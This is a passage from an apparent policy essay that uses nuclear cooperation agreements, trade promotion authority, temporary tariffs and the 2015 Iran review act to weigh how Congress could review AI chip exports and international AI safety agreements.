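The same reasoning applies to frontier models. If a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights, a later Congress cannot get the copies back, but it could still cancel a standing rule about which models need testing or which chips need a licence. The administration's January 2026 rule on H200 sales is such a rule, but by January 2029 it would have missed the lookback's cutoff by more than two years, unless the department had failed to submit it to Congress.

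Some long-term permissions can be structured so that Congress could still cancel them. A large chip licence could run in six-month stages, with a new notice to Congress before each one, so that some chips would still be undelivered when a newly elected majority took office. Renting chips leaves Congress more control than selling them. If a Chinese company uses American chips over the internet, the owner can cut off access the day the company's permission ends, although the company would keep any model it had already trained.

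## Nuclear cooperation: one law that uses both defaults

Congress can use different defaults for exports of the same kind. The Atomic Energy Act does this for civilian nuclear exports, and the buyer's promises determine which default applies. Before an American company can sell another country a reactor or its fuel, the two governments need a 123 agreement, named after the section of the act that sets its terms. An agreement that meets nine conditions takes effect unless Congress disapproves it, but one that the president has exempted from any of those conditions needs Congress's approval.

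### The nine conditions

Kerr and Nikitin (2025), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, describe the conditions as guarantees that the agreement must contain:

- permanent safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping, on everything the United States supplies;
- inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the country's peaceful nuclear activity, unless it is a recognized nuclear-weapon state;
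- no use in explosives or for any other military purpose;
- an American right to take the goods back if the country tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards;
- no transfer to anyone else without American consent;
- physical security for nuclear material;
- no enrichment or reprocessing without American approval, because both processes can yield material for a bomb;
- American approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium;
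- the same terms for anything the country makes with sensitive technology from the United States.

A country that opens all its nuclear sites to inspectors can therefore get the easier default, while one that refuses has to wait for a vote. This sorts agreements only roughly by risk. China and Russia both qualify for the easier default because the requirement to open all sites does not apply to the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

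The president can grant an exemption only after finding that insisting on the condition would seriously harm American efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, or otherwise endanger security.

The timetable is the same for both defaults. The president consults the two foreign affairs committees for 30 days, and Congress then has 60 days to act. Presidents tend to approve an agreement before they send it to Congress, so the consultation comes too late to shape their decision. The count pauses whenever either house adjourns for more than three days, and it restarts if that Congress ends before the period is over. A president therefore cannot let the period run out during a recess, as he can with arms sales.

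Members also have a better route to a vote than they do on arms sales. Congressional leaders introduce a resolution at the start of the 60 days, and a committee that has not reported it after 45 days loses control of it. Senators then vote without debate on whether to take it up. The House still depends on its Rules Committee to arrange a vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* explains. But in June 2008, Senate committee leaders introduced a resolution approving the Russian agreement, which needed no approval, and the Congressional Research Service thought this might prevent a resolution of disapproval from using the expedited procedure.

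### Fuel for India, and three agreements

An early test came in 1980, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, refused to license a shipment of fuel for India's Tarapur power station. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and would not let inspectors into all its facilities. President Carter authorized the shipment by executive order. Congress could stop such an order by concurrent resolution within 60 days of session, under a provision that survives in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. The House voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate narrowly declined to, and it went ahead. If the law had required Congress to approve the shipment, the House could have blocked it alone.

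The 1985 agreement with China fell under the easier default, so it would have taken effect if Congress had done nothing. Instead, Congress passed a law that approved the agreement but barred export licences until the president reported on China's nonproliferation policies and certified that it would use the goods only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China. President Clinton issued the certification in January 1998, and exports became possible that March, more than 12 years after the agreement. This was the longest delay in any of these cases, even though the agreement fell under the default that is supposed to be weaker.

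India came before Congress again in 2008, this time with a full agreement. Because India still refused to open all its facilities to inspection, Congress had passed a law in 2006 that let the president exempt it from some of the conditions but kept the requirement for a vote of approval. President George W. Bush sent the agreement to Congress on 10 September 2008. The House approved it on 27 September and the Senate on 1 October, and Bush signed the approval on 8 October. The process took 28 days, less than a third of the wait for a country on the easier track, because Congress set aside the usual waiting periods. Congress can evidently approve an agreement quickly if most members want it, though this approval followed years of preparation.

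Congress attached conditions to its approval. The *United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act* (2008) required the president to certify, before it took effect, that the agreement would not help India make nuclear weapons. The Act also barred export licences until India's new safeguards agreement with the IAEA was in force and India had filed a list of its civilian facilities that matched its published plan.

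The act also put any later arrangement for reprocessing American fuel in India under disapproval review, which would last 30 days of session. The two governments signed one in July 2010, and it took effect because Congress did not object. So Congress voted on whether to cooperate with India at all, but needed to vote on the reprocessing arrangement only if it wanted to stop it.

Bush submitted the Russian agreement in May 2008 and withdrew it on 8 September, after Russia's military action in Georgia. That was the 59th of the 90 days. Congress expected to adjourn for good on 26 September, which would have been only the 77th day, so even without the withdrawal, the count might have had to start over in 2009. The agreement took effect in January 2011, under President Obama.

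### Saudi Arabia

The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, says it meets all nine conditions and so needs no vote of approval.

The nine conditions do not address critics' two main concerns about the Saudi agreement. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA stronger inspection powers to help it find undeclared nuclear sites. A substitute arrangement allows inspections at short notice, but apparently only at sites where the two countries work together. The agreement could also allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and the Saudi crown prince said in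 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

The Additional Protocol dates from 1997, after Congress toughened the conditions in 1978. Congress put a separate rule for it in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 instead of adding it to the list. A president who wants an agreement with a country that lacks the protocol must first send Congress a report justifying the agreement and then wait 90 days. The Saudi agreement was the first to need such a report, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The administration sent the report in November 2025, nine months before it sent the agreement, so the 90-day wait probably didn't delay the agreement. If Congress had made the protocol a tenth condition, Trump would have needed a vote in Congress to approve the agreement.

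Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to change the default for Saudi Arabia. In March he and six other senators introduced *S. 4243* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require a joint resolution of approval for any Saudi agreement. In October he and Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a resolution of disapproval instead, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026).

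On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up that resolution (Zengerle, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Three Republicans voted with the Democrats. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was absent after a stroke, but his vote would only have produced a tie, and a tied motion fails. The agreement takes effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

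The resolution was further from blocking the deal than the close vote suggests, because Trump could have vetoed it and its supporters were 17 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. An approval requirement might not have stopped the deal in the Senate either, since the 50 senators who opposed the resolution could have passed one approving the deal.

The default would have mattered far more if Trump had sent the agreement a month later. After early October, 90 days could not have passed before the old Congress ended, so the count would have started again in January under the Democratic majorities elected to both houses in November. Democrats could have passed a resolution of disapproval, but Trump could have vetoed it. Under an approval requirement, they could have stopped the agreement by doing nothing.

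The sponsors say they will return to the issue in the new Congress. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that the new Congress could also make the agreement hard to carry out. It could, for example, bar export licences until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol, much as Congress did with China, though Trump could veto that too. Members have some time, because the joint study would end around December 2028. A decision on enrichment could therefore come in the last weeks of Trump's term. Requiring a vote at that point would be narrower than Markey's bill and would apply to the step critics fear most.

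### Few cases, and presidents choose them

| Case | Default | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for India, 1980 | Goes ahead unless both houses object | The House objected, the Senate did not | Shipment went ahead |
| China, 1985 | Takes effect unless disapproved | Approved it with conditions, later suspended cooperation | No exports until 1998 |
| India, 2008 | Barred until approved | Approved it with conditions in 28 days | In force in December 2008 |
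| Russia, 2008 | Takes effect unless disapproved | Held a hearing | Withdrawn, then in force in January 2011 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Takes effect unless disapproved | Senate refused to take up a resolution | Due in force on 14 December |

Congress did not permanently block any of these deals under either default. The record is weak evidence that an approval requirement is faster and no harder to satisfy, because only one of the agreements needed approval, and Bush sent it to a Congress that had already passed a law to make it possible. A president who expects to lose an approval vote can also choose not to submit the agreement, so this table may omit deals that an approval requirement prevented.

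Presidents also choose the terms of these agreements. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement in force relies on the president's own power to grant exemptions, though Congress wrote a special law for India. This could mean sorting works, and that negotiators insist on the nine conditions, and buyers accept them, to avoid a vote. But most countries had already accepted full inspections when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they may have given up very little to get the easier default.

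The Saudi agreement points to a drawback of sorting agreements by a list of conditions. Once an agreement meets those conditions, negotiators gain nothing under section 123 by asking for more. Marco Rubio, now the secretary of state, once wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi deal should meet that standard. Both men supported the agreement even though it required neither the Additional Protocol nor an end to enrichment.

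The evidence about conditions is better than the evidence about defaults. Congress delayed exports to China and attached terms to the Indian agreement by passing laws that the president was willing to sign. The approval requirement made this easier with India, because Bush needed Congress to pass a law and so had a reason to accept its terms.

### Sorting chip deals by their safeguards

A chip law could copy this structure. The United States would sign a framework agreement with a foreign government or a large buyer, and the Commerce Department would then license shipments under it. Congress would review the agreement rather than each shipment. Kerr and Nikitin list about two dozen nuclear agreements, most of them lasting 30 years, so this approach could need far fewer votes than Krishnamoorthi's bill, which would require one for every sale.

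Most of the nuclear conditions have a rough equivalent for chips. An agreement might qualify for disapproval review if it provided for:

- a register of every chip and its location, which inspectors can check at short notice;
- inspection of all the buyer's large data centres, including those without American chips;
- no work for armed forces or intelligence services;
- no resale, and no renting of computing time to others, without American consent;
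- a way for an American company to switch the chips off if the buyer breaks the terms;
- American consent before the buyer trains a model above a set size or moves its weights elsewhere.

Training a very large model is the nearest equivalent to enrichment, because it is the step where ordinary equipment can produce something dangerous. Inspecting all of a buyer's data centres matters because the buyer could otherwise use American chips for civilian work and free its other chips for the army. The substitute inspections in the Saudi agreement leave a similar gap.

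An agreement that lacked any of these safeguards would need Congress's approval. That is more flexible than Mast's bill, which denies a licence to any sale that the Commerce Department cannot certify. It would also be stricter in one respect, because Mast's exemption for trusted operators would let an American company ship chips to a data centre it runs in a Gulf state without the usual licences. Under this approach, the company could probably meet all six conditions, but its agreement would take effect only if Congress did not object. A direct sale to a Chinese company such as ZTE would almost certainly need a vote, because ZTE is very unlikely to open all its data centres to American inspectors.

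The comparison with nuclear exports is weakest when it comes to inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples, and the IAEA has decades of practice. No such agency exists for chips, and a data centre training a military model may look much like one training a chatbot. A register and an off switch would be easier to check than a promise not to do military work. If unverifiable promises counted as safeguards, a buyer could qualify for the easier default just by signing them. It might be better to start with testable conditions and treat the rest as additional terms.

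The list would also need to change more easily than the nuclear one has. Congress could let the Commerce Department add conditions on its own but require a new law to remove one. Agreements could last three years rather than 30, so that each renewal had to meet the conditions on the list at that time.

Section 128 of the Atomic Energy Act offers another way to limit the number of votes on buyers that fail a condition. It covers exports to countries that refuse full inspections. When the president waives the inspection requirement for a country, Congress reviews the first export licence, and then the first one issued after each further 12 months. If Congress objects, exports to that country stop for the rest of that Congress unless the president reopens the matter and Congress lets him. Section 128 still relies on concurrent resolutions, whereas a chip law would have to use joint ones. But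 a yearly vote on each risky buyer seems manageable, and members would have a year's evidence of how the buyer had used its chips.

### Who certifies, and what a false certificate costs

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the State Department assesses in writing how an agreement meets the nine conditions and consults the director of national intelligence on a classified annex. Either foreign affairs committee can also ask the departments of state, energy and defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whether the safeguards are adequate. The president then decides, and an objection from one of these agencies does not change the default.

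A chip law could give such objections more weight. The Commerce Department should probably not certify safeguards alone, because it also promotes American exports. The law could require separate signatures from the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence, and send the agreement to Congress for approval if any of them refused. The president can dismiss all three, so they would not be an independent check, but he would have to overrule them in public. Congress could not give the same power to one of its own committees, because that would be a legislative veto. Inspectors would report where the chips are, and neither the chipmaker nor the buyer should choose or pay them.

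False certificates would come from two sources, which call for different penalties. Suppose a seller lies about a buyer's safeguards to win a sale that would otherwise have failed, and makes $200 million in profit. If inspectors catch one such lie in four, the fine has to exceed $800 million for lying to lose money on average. If they catch one in two, it only has to exceed $400 million. The threat of losing future sales would also deter lying, at least when the buyer expects to keep ordering.

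Fines would do little about an official who certifies a bad deal because the president wants it. The Atomic Energy Act cuts off exports to countries that break their promises, but only if the president finds that a country has materially violated its agreement. He may be the same president who vouched for that country. He can also waive the cut-off, and the waiver takes effect after 60 days of session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

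A chip law could reverse that default if the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that a certificate was false. All undelivered chips would then be held back until Congress voted to release them, and the American company could switch off those already delivered. The default should reverse even if the false certificate was an honest mistake, since the chips are just as dangerous either way. Personal penalties should apply only to officials who knew the certificate was false, because otherwise careful officials might refuse to certify anything.

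## Whether a required vote blocks deals: the record of trade agreements

The most common objection to requiring approval is that Congress would be too slow or too divided to vote, and good deals would fail for lack of a vote. Trade agreements are a better test of this than a single nuclear agreement with India, because Congress has approved 18 of them since 1979 and voted none down. But some waited years for a vote, one of the largest never got one, and presidents now make many trade deals without seeking Congress's approval.

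### Why Congress promised a quick vote

For about 150 years Congress set tariff rates itself. In 1934 it began letting presidents cut tariffs by agreement with other countries, within limits it fixed in advance and without a further vote. By the 1960s negotiators were also bargaining over other trade barriers, such as how customs officers valued imports, and those agreements required changes to American law.

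Congress passed a resolution in 1966 telling the Johnson administration not to make such commitments. The administration made two anyway, and Congress declined to carry them out, as Fergusson (2015) recounts in *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*. Other governments then had good reason to doubt that the United States would honor the agreements it signed.

The Trade Act of 1974 required Congress's approval for agreements that went beyond tariffs, but provided for a quick vote without amendments. People called this procedure the fast track until 2002, when Congress renamed it trade promotion authority.

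### From goals to a final vote

Congress starts by listing what it wants from negotiations. The most recent law, from 2015, set objectives on subjects from farm exports to digital trade, and an agreement that made no progress on them could lose its quick vote. The president must notify Congress 90 days before talks begin and again 90 days before signing, and must publish the text 60 days before signing. After signing, he has 60 days to list the laws that would have to change, and the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, has 105 days to report on the agreement's economic effects.

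The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) shows how long the process takes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019), President Trump notified Congress of talks with Canada and Mexico on 18 May 2017, and the talks began 90 days later. He notified Congress on 31 August 2018 that he intended to sign the agreement, signed it on 30 November and sent Congress the list of legal changes on 29 January 2019. Congress still had no bill by then, more than 20 months after the first notice.

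Members are supposed to influence the deal during those months. Some serve as official advisers to the negotiators, and officials must consult the main trade committees. Congress's audit office found that officials consulted extensively between 2002 and 2007, but many congressional staff complained that the meetings were more like briefings and left too little time to suggest changes.

The committees also hold a "mock markup", a rehearsal in which they amend a draft of the bill before the president formally submits it. The president does not have to accept the changes. The Senate Finance Committee unanimously supported an amendment to the bill for an agreement with Oman, but President George W. Bush left the amendment out, and the bill passed anyway.

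The president can then submit the implementing bill, which approves the agreement and changes the law to match it, whenever he likes. Once he does, the deadlines are strict:

- House committees have 45 days of session to report the bill, or they lose control of it.
- The House has 15 more days to finish with it, with at most 20 hours of debate.
- The Senate Finance Committee can keep the House's bill for up to 15 days.
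- The Senate has a final 15 days, also with at most 20 hours of debate.

The process takes at most 90 days of session, which can spread over many months. Neither house can amend the bill, and a simple majority passes it.

### Eighteen approved, none voted down

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) counts 17 approved agreements since 1979. It omits the first fast-track bill, which implemented a large package of multilateral agreements in 1979, so the total is 18. All but one passed under trade promotion authority. The exception, an uncontroversial agreement with Jordan, passed both houses by voice vote.

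The 2005 agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) came closest to failing, passing the House by two votes. The table includes the quickest approval, the closest votes and the longest waits.

| Agreement | Signed | Approval became law | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | April 1985 | June 1985 | 422–0 | Voice vote |
| NAFTA | December 1992 | December 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 |
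| Australia | May 2004 | August 2004 | 314–109 | 80–16 |
| CAFTA-DR | May 2004 | August 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| Oman | January 2006 | September 2006 | 221–205 | 62–32 |
| Peru | April 2006 | December 2007 | 285–132 | 77–18 |
| Colombia | November 2006 | October 2011 | 262–167 | 66–33 |
| South Korea | June 2007 | October 2011 | 278–151 | 83–15 |
| Panama | June 2007 | October 2011 | 300–129 | 77–22 |
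| Trans-Pacific Partnership | February 2016 | Never | No vote | No vote |
| United States, Mexico and Canada | November 2018 | January 2020 | 385–41 | 89–10 |

Excluding the 1979 package, the median time from signature to approval was about 11 months. That is slow compared with an arms sale, but not prohibitively long for agreements that change tariffs and rules across whole economies.

The perfect record makes the process look better than it is, though, because presidents usually arrange the timing of a bill with congressional leaders and can choose not to send one they expect to lose. Finding out what the requirement blocks means looking at what happened before the votes.

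### Where trade deals get stuck

When Democrats took control of Congress in 2007, the Bush administration had signed or was about to sign trade agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Many Democrats would not approve them as they stood. In May 2007 the administration agreed with congressional leaders to revise all four. The partner countries would have to make enforceable commitments to five basic labour rights and follow several environmental treaties. The changes would also let patients abroad get generic drugs sooner.

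Congress voted on the Peru agreement that year but not on the Colombian one. Bush submitted the Colombian bill in April 2008, which started the deadlines for a vote. On 10 April the House voted 224 to 195 that the deadlines would not apply to this bill. Members still could not have amended it, but they no longer had to vote on it, and it expired when that Congress ended.

Either house can set aside such a guarantee, but it still made some difference, because opponents needed a majority of the House on a recorded vote to keep the bill off the floor. Without the guarantee, the Speaker could have done so by herself.

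All three remaining agreements passed on 12 October 2011, each by a margin of at least 90 votes in the House. These large majorities suggest that the requirement had long delayed popular deals. But Fergusson attributes part of the delay to members who used the agreements to press for policy changes in the partner countries, and negotiators also changed the South Korean text again after signing. Some of the delay therefore led to concessions, although exporters who waited nearly five years for the Colombian agreement might not have thought them worth the wait.

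The Trans-Pacific Partnership is the clearest case of a deal that the requirement stopped. The United States and 11 other countries signed it in February 2016. President Obama had trade promotion authority, so he could have forced a vote, but he left office without submitting a bill, presumably because he expected to lose. President Trump withdrew in January 2017. American law stayed the same, but the other 11 countries signed the agreement with limited changes. Other countries could also go ahead without the United States if Congress left an international AI agreement waiting.

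Trump's own North American agreement came closer to the outcome supporters of approval votes hope for. Democrats won the House just before he signed it, and they wanted stronger enforcement of its labour rules and less protection for expensive drugs. The three governments signed amendments on 10 December 2019, and nine days later the House approved the agreement by 385 to 41.

The trade record is much better evidence of congressional influence than the arms sales record. The clearest concession on arms sales came in 1986, when Reagan removed missiles from a proposed sale while the Senate was one vote from overriding his veto. In trade, ordinary majorities have repeatedly changed agreements that presidents had already signed, because the president needed their votes and could not get an agreement approved by using a veto.

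A drawback of this bargaining is that a member whose vote decides the outcome can ask for protection for a local industry as easily as for better labour standards. The Bush administration made concessions to sugar, textile and labour interests to get CAFTA-DR through Congress.

### The harder vote is on the procedure

Congress gives presidents trade promotion authority only for limited periods, and renewing it has often been harder than approving the agreements. The House rejected a renewal by 180 votes to 243 in 1998. It passed the next one by 215 to 212 in 2002, and 11 agreements eventually became law under that renewal. In 2015 the House approved the authority but rejected a linked programme of aid to workers, so the whole bill failed. Six days later the House passed the authority separately, by ten votes.

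The authority lapsed from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2015, and it lapsed again on 1 July 2021. It has been unavailable for new agreements during more than 20 of the 52 years since it began. A president can still negotiate during a lapse, and an agreement signed before the lapse can still get its quick vote, as Colombia's did. But a foreign government that starts talks during a lapse has no assurance that Congress will vote on the agreement, or that it will vote on the text as negotiated.

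An AI law could avoid this by making the procedure permanent. Fergusson describes a trade proposal under which the fast track would never expire, but both houses would have to approve each negotiation and its goals before talks began. Congress would then vote twice on every agreement, and the first vote would come early enough to shape the deal, a stage at which congressional staff say they now have too little influence.

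### Deals that skip the vote

A president can also avoid a required vote by making a smaller deal. Limited agreements have generally not needed changes to American law, so presidents have not needed Congress to approve them. The first Trump administration made limited agreements with Japan on tariffs and digital trade, and it made the "phase one" agreement with China. The Biden administration made one with Japan on critical minerals.

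Congress pushed back once, over a 2023 agreement with Taiwan. It passed a law that approved the agreement after the fact, set conditions for its entry into force and required consultation on later ones.

Trump went much further in 2025, when he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, to put tariffs on most countries. He then offered Britain, the European Union, Japan and others lower rates in return for concessions, and did not ask Congress to approve those deals. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law does not allow tariffs at all, and the government had to refund importers.

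Skipping Congress was quick but made the deals less secure. Trump's partners had made concessions to escape tariffs that turned out to be illegal, whereas a tariff schedule that Congress has approved does not depend on a president's reading of an emergency law. Presidents will probably still make deals this way while the authority is lapsed and the alternative is a slow, uncertain vote. After Democrats won both houses in November, LeClercq (2026) argued in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* that taking back the tariff power would not be enough.

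### The tariff that needed a vote to continue

Trump first replaced the illegal tariffs with tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president add tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days. Only an act of Congress can extend them. The idea goes back to President Nixon, who imposed a surcharge of up to 10 percent for 127 days in 1971. Importers sued, and Nixon asked Congress for clearer authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974*.

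Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff under section 122 on the day of the Supreme Court's decision. It covered imports from all countries, with some exceptions, and ran from 24 February to 24 July, as White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff in Plan to Replace IEEPA* explains. The day after the decision, he said he would raise the tariff to 15 percent, but it stayed at 10.

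Even Trump's allies in Congress were not convinced about writing his tariffs into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress’s Problem* (2026). By July, Congress looked unlikely to extend the tariff because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the midterm elections were close, as Wiseman (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*. Congress let the tariff expire on schedule, according to Strixsmart's online guide, *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026*.

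The deadline worked in that the tariff ended without its opponents having to pass anything, let alone override a veto. Yet importers got little relief, because the administration announced new tariffs on 60 countries the day before the old one expired, as Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*. The new tariffs rested on section 301 of the same act, which requires a finding that a country's trade practices are unfair but not a vote of Congress. The president therefore had to find a new legal basis for his tariffs, but he did not have to win a majority in Congress.

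Industry insiders told Bridges, in *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon*, that the administration could also reimpose the tariffs under section 122 itself. If a president can start a new 150-day period whenever the last one ends, the limit does little to restrict how long the tariffs last.

Section 122 also has no expedited procedure for an extension, so the lack of a vote doesn't show that most members opposed the tariff. Congress can extend a trade measure when enough members want to. Less than six weeks after the tariff expired, it renewed tariff exemptions for African countries and Haiti by adding them to a government funding bill. The exemptions now run to the end of 2028 and had support from both parties, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, also backed them.

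An AI law that let officials act first but required a vote of Congress to continue would need to fix both problems. Suppose the commerce secretary could grant a 150-day exemption to a model that failed its safety assessment. The law should bar the secretary from exempting the same model again, or reaching the same result under another statute, unless Congress approves. It should also guarantee that Congress votes. Otherwise, a model that hospitals depended on could lose its exemption because a committee chair never took up the matter.

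### What the guarantee adds, and who would lobby for an AI deal

The guaranteed vote has probably changed fewer outcomes than is often thought. The House usually sets aside the statutory procedure and takes up trade bills under special rules from its Rules Committee. House leaders could arrange this without any trade law. The Senate does use the procedure, mainly to avoid filibusters, but CAFTA-DR is the only agreement that passed a recorded final vote there with fewer than 60 senators in favour. The others could probably have overcome a filibuster, though it might have taken time.

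The ban on amendments may matter more than the guaranteed vote. If members could rewrite an agreement after the president had signed it, the other government would have to negotiate twice, and it would hold back its best offer for the second round. With the ban, members have to make their demands before the bill arrives, while negotiators can still raise them with the other government. Krishnamoorthi's chip bill includes neither a guaranteed vote nor a ban on amendments, so its approval requirement would be considerably more likely to cause paralysis than the one for trade agreements.

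Business support, as well as procedure, helped these agreements pass. Companies that expected to export more had a strong reason to lobby for them, and Congress gave business an official role in the process. By 2015, trade negotiators had 28 private-sector advisory committees with more than 700 advisers.

Nvidia and AMD already lobby on export controls, and a required vote on a chip sale worth billions of dollars would give them a specific decision to lobby on. Their lobbying would make Congress less likely to ignore a large sale, but it would also make the vote a weaker safeguard, since members would hear far more from the seller than from anyone worried about the buyer. Nvidia may lobby less for sales to China while it expects no revenue from them, though one large order could change that. A developer that wanted an exemption for a model would have much the same incentive to lobby, as would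 the businesses waiting to use it.

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would have a much harder time winning approval. Everyone would benefit a little from a lower risk of disaster, but few companies would gain sales, and the costs would fall on a handful of very rich firms. Advocacy groups would support the agreement, but they don't employ thousands of people in a senator's state. Some American labs might also support it if it held back their Chinese rivals. On balance, a general approval requirement for AI could allow large chip sales while blocking safety agreements, which is nearly the opposite of what most of its supporters want.

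Negotiators could try to create the lobby that an AI agreement lacks. If countries that accepted limits and inspections also got easier access to American chips, Nvidia would have a reason to want the agreement approved. Congress would have to vote on the whole package without amendments, because otherwise members could approve the chip sales and remove the limits.

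## Whether an AI agreement would reach Congress at all

Congress would vote on a package of chip sales and safety limits only if the president had to submit it. That depends mainly on the form he chooses for the agreement, and he has plenty of choice for AI agreements.

### The forms and their votes

Presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements rather than treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Congress can approve an executive agreement by statute after the president signs it, as it does for trade agreements, but presidents make most executive agreements without such a vote, claiming they already have the authority.

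According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department most often cites a statute as its authority to make an international agreement, but the statute doesn't always mention agreements. For example, the department based a flood-control agreement with Canada partly on a law that provided the money. Sometimes it cites an earlier treaty. Sometimes it cites only the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, as it did for a security agreement with Ukraine. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that presidents made on their own authority to settle claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about how far that authority extends beyond such claims.

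A president can also make a political commitment, which is a promise that isn't binding under international law. The State Department has cited only Article II of the Constitution as its legal authority for every such commitment it has published since late 2023, including an understanding among several countries on the responsible military use of AI.

| Form | Vote it needs | If Congress does nothing |
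|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The United States cannot join |
| Executive agreement that needs approval by statute | A majority of each house | It cannot take effect |
| Executive agreement under an existing statute or treaty | None | It takes effect |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | It takes effect |
| Political commitment | None | It takes effect, without legal force |

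A president who expects opposition in Congress has a reason to use one of the last three. Congress can narrow that choice by law, and it has barred presidents from joining certain kinds of agreement unless the Senate consents or a statute authorizes it.

### What Congress hears about

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of executive agreements. The State Department's rules long left out non-binding commitments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* explains. In 2022 Congress extended the requirement to many of these commitments, with amendments that took effect in September 2023.

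The secretary must now report every month to the party leaders in both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees. The report must include the text of every agreement that officials signed in the previous month, even if it is not yet in force, and a detailed description of the legal authority for it. The same requirements apply to any non-binding instrument that could reasonably have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about in writing. The department must also publish most of the texts.

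The written request gives the minority party some leverage. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used it to ask about the detention in El Salvador of people removed from the United States. The department included the diplomatic notes in its May report to Congress.

The act has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and these bodies will probably handle some of the most sensitive understandings. It also does not clearly require officials to write down non-binding oral promises, though they must write down legally binding oral agreements.

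Compliance has also been uneven. In June 2026 Congress's audit office told the State Department to make its reports more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare has sued over late and missing publications, and on 31 August a federal court let the case proceed.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the act "only the starting point". Even a report that fully complies with it comes after the agreement is signed, and triggers no waiting period or vote.

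### The Iran deal of 2015

Congress once arranged to review a political commitment before the United States carried it out. On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran would accept tight limits on its nuclear programme, and the others would ease sanctions after inspectors verified its first steps. The deal was not legally binding, so President Obama did not seek the Senate's consent, and the sanctions laws already allowed him to waive many sanctions.

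Congress had prepared for this two months earlier. The U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015) covers any American agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". The president has five days to send Congress the text, any side agreements, an assessment of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and a certification that the agreement meets American security goals. He then cannot ease statutory sanctions for 30 days. For an agreement that arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015, the wait was 60 days, to allow for the summer recess. (The longer summer notice in the later chip bills uses the same two dates.)

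The president can start sanctions relief early if Congress enacts a resolution of approval, but cannot give relief if it enacts a resolution of disapproval. If Congress does neither, he can do so once the review period ends. The act also states that it "does not require a vote by Congress" for the agreement to begin.

The act deals with vetoes better than Mast's chip bill. Once both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the president cannot ease sanctions for 12 days. If he vetoes the resolution, he has to wait 10 more days while Congress tries to override the veto. But the act has no expedited procedure for the resolution, so its supporters needed 60 senators to end debate.

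Obama's administration sent the papers on 19 July, and the 60 days ran until 17 September.

| Date in September 2015 | House of Congress | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | House | Declare that Obama had not complied with the act | 245–186 |
| 10 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 58–42 (60 needed) |
| 11 | House | Approve the deal | 162–269 |
| 11 | House | Suspend his power to ease sanctions until January 2017 | 247–186 |
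| 15 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 56–42 (60 needed) |
| 17 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 56–42 (60 needed) |

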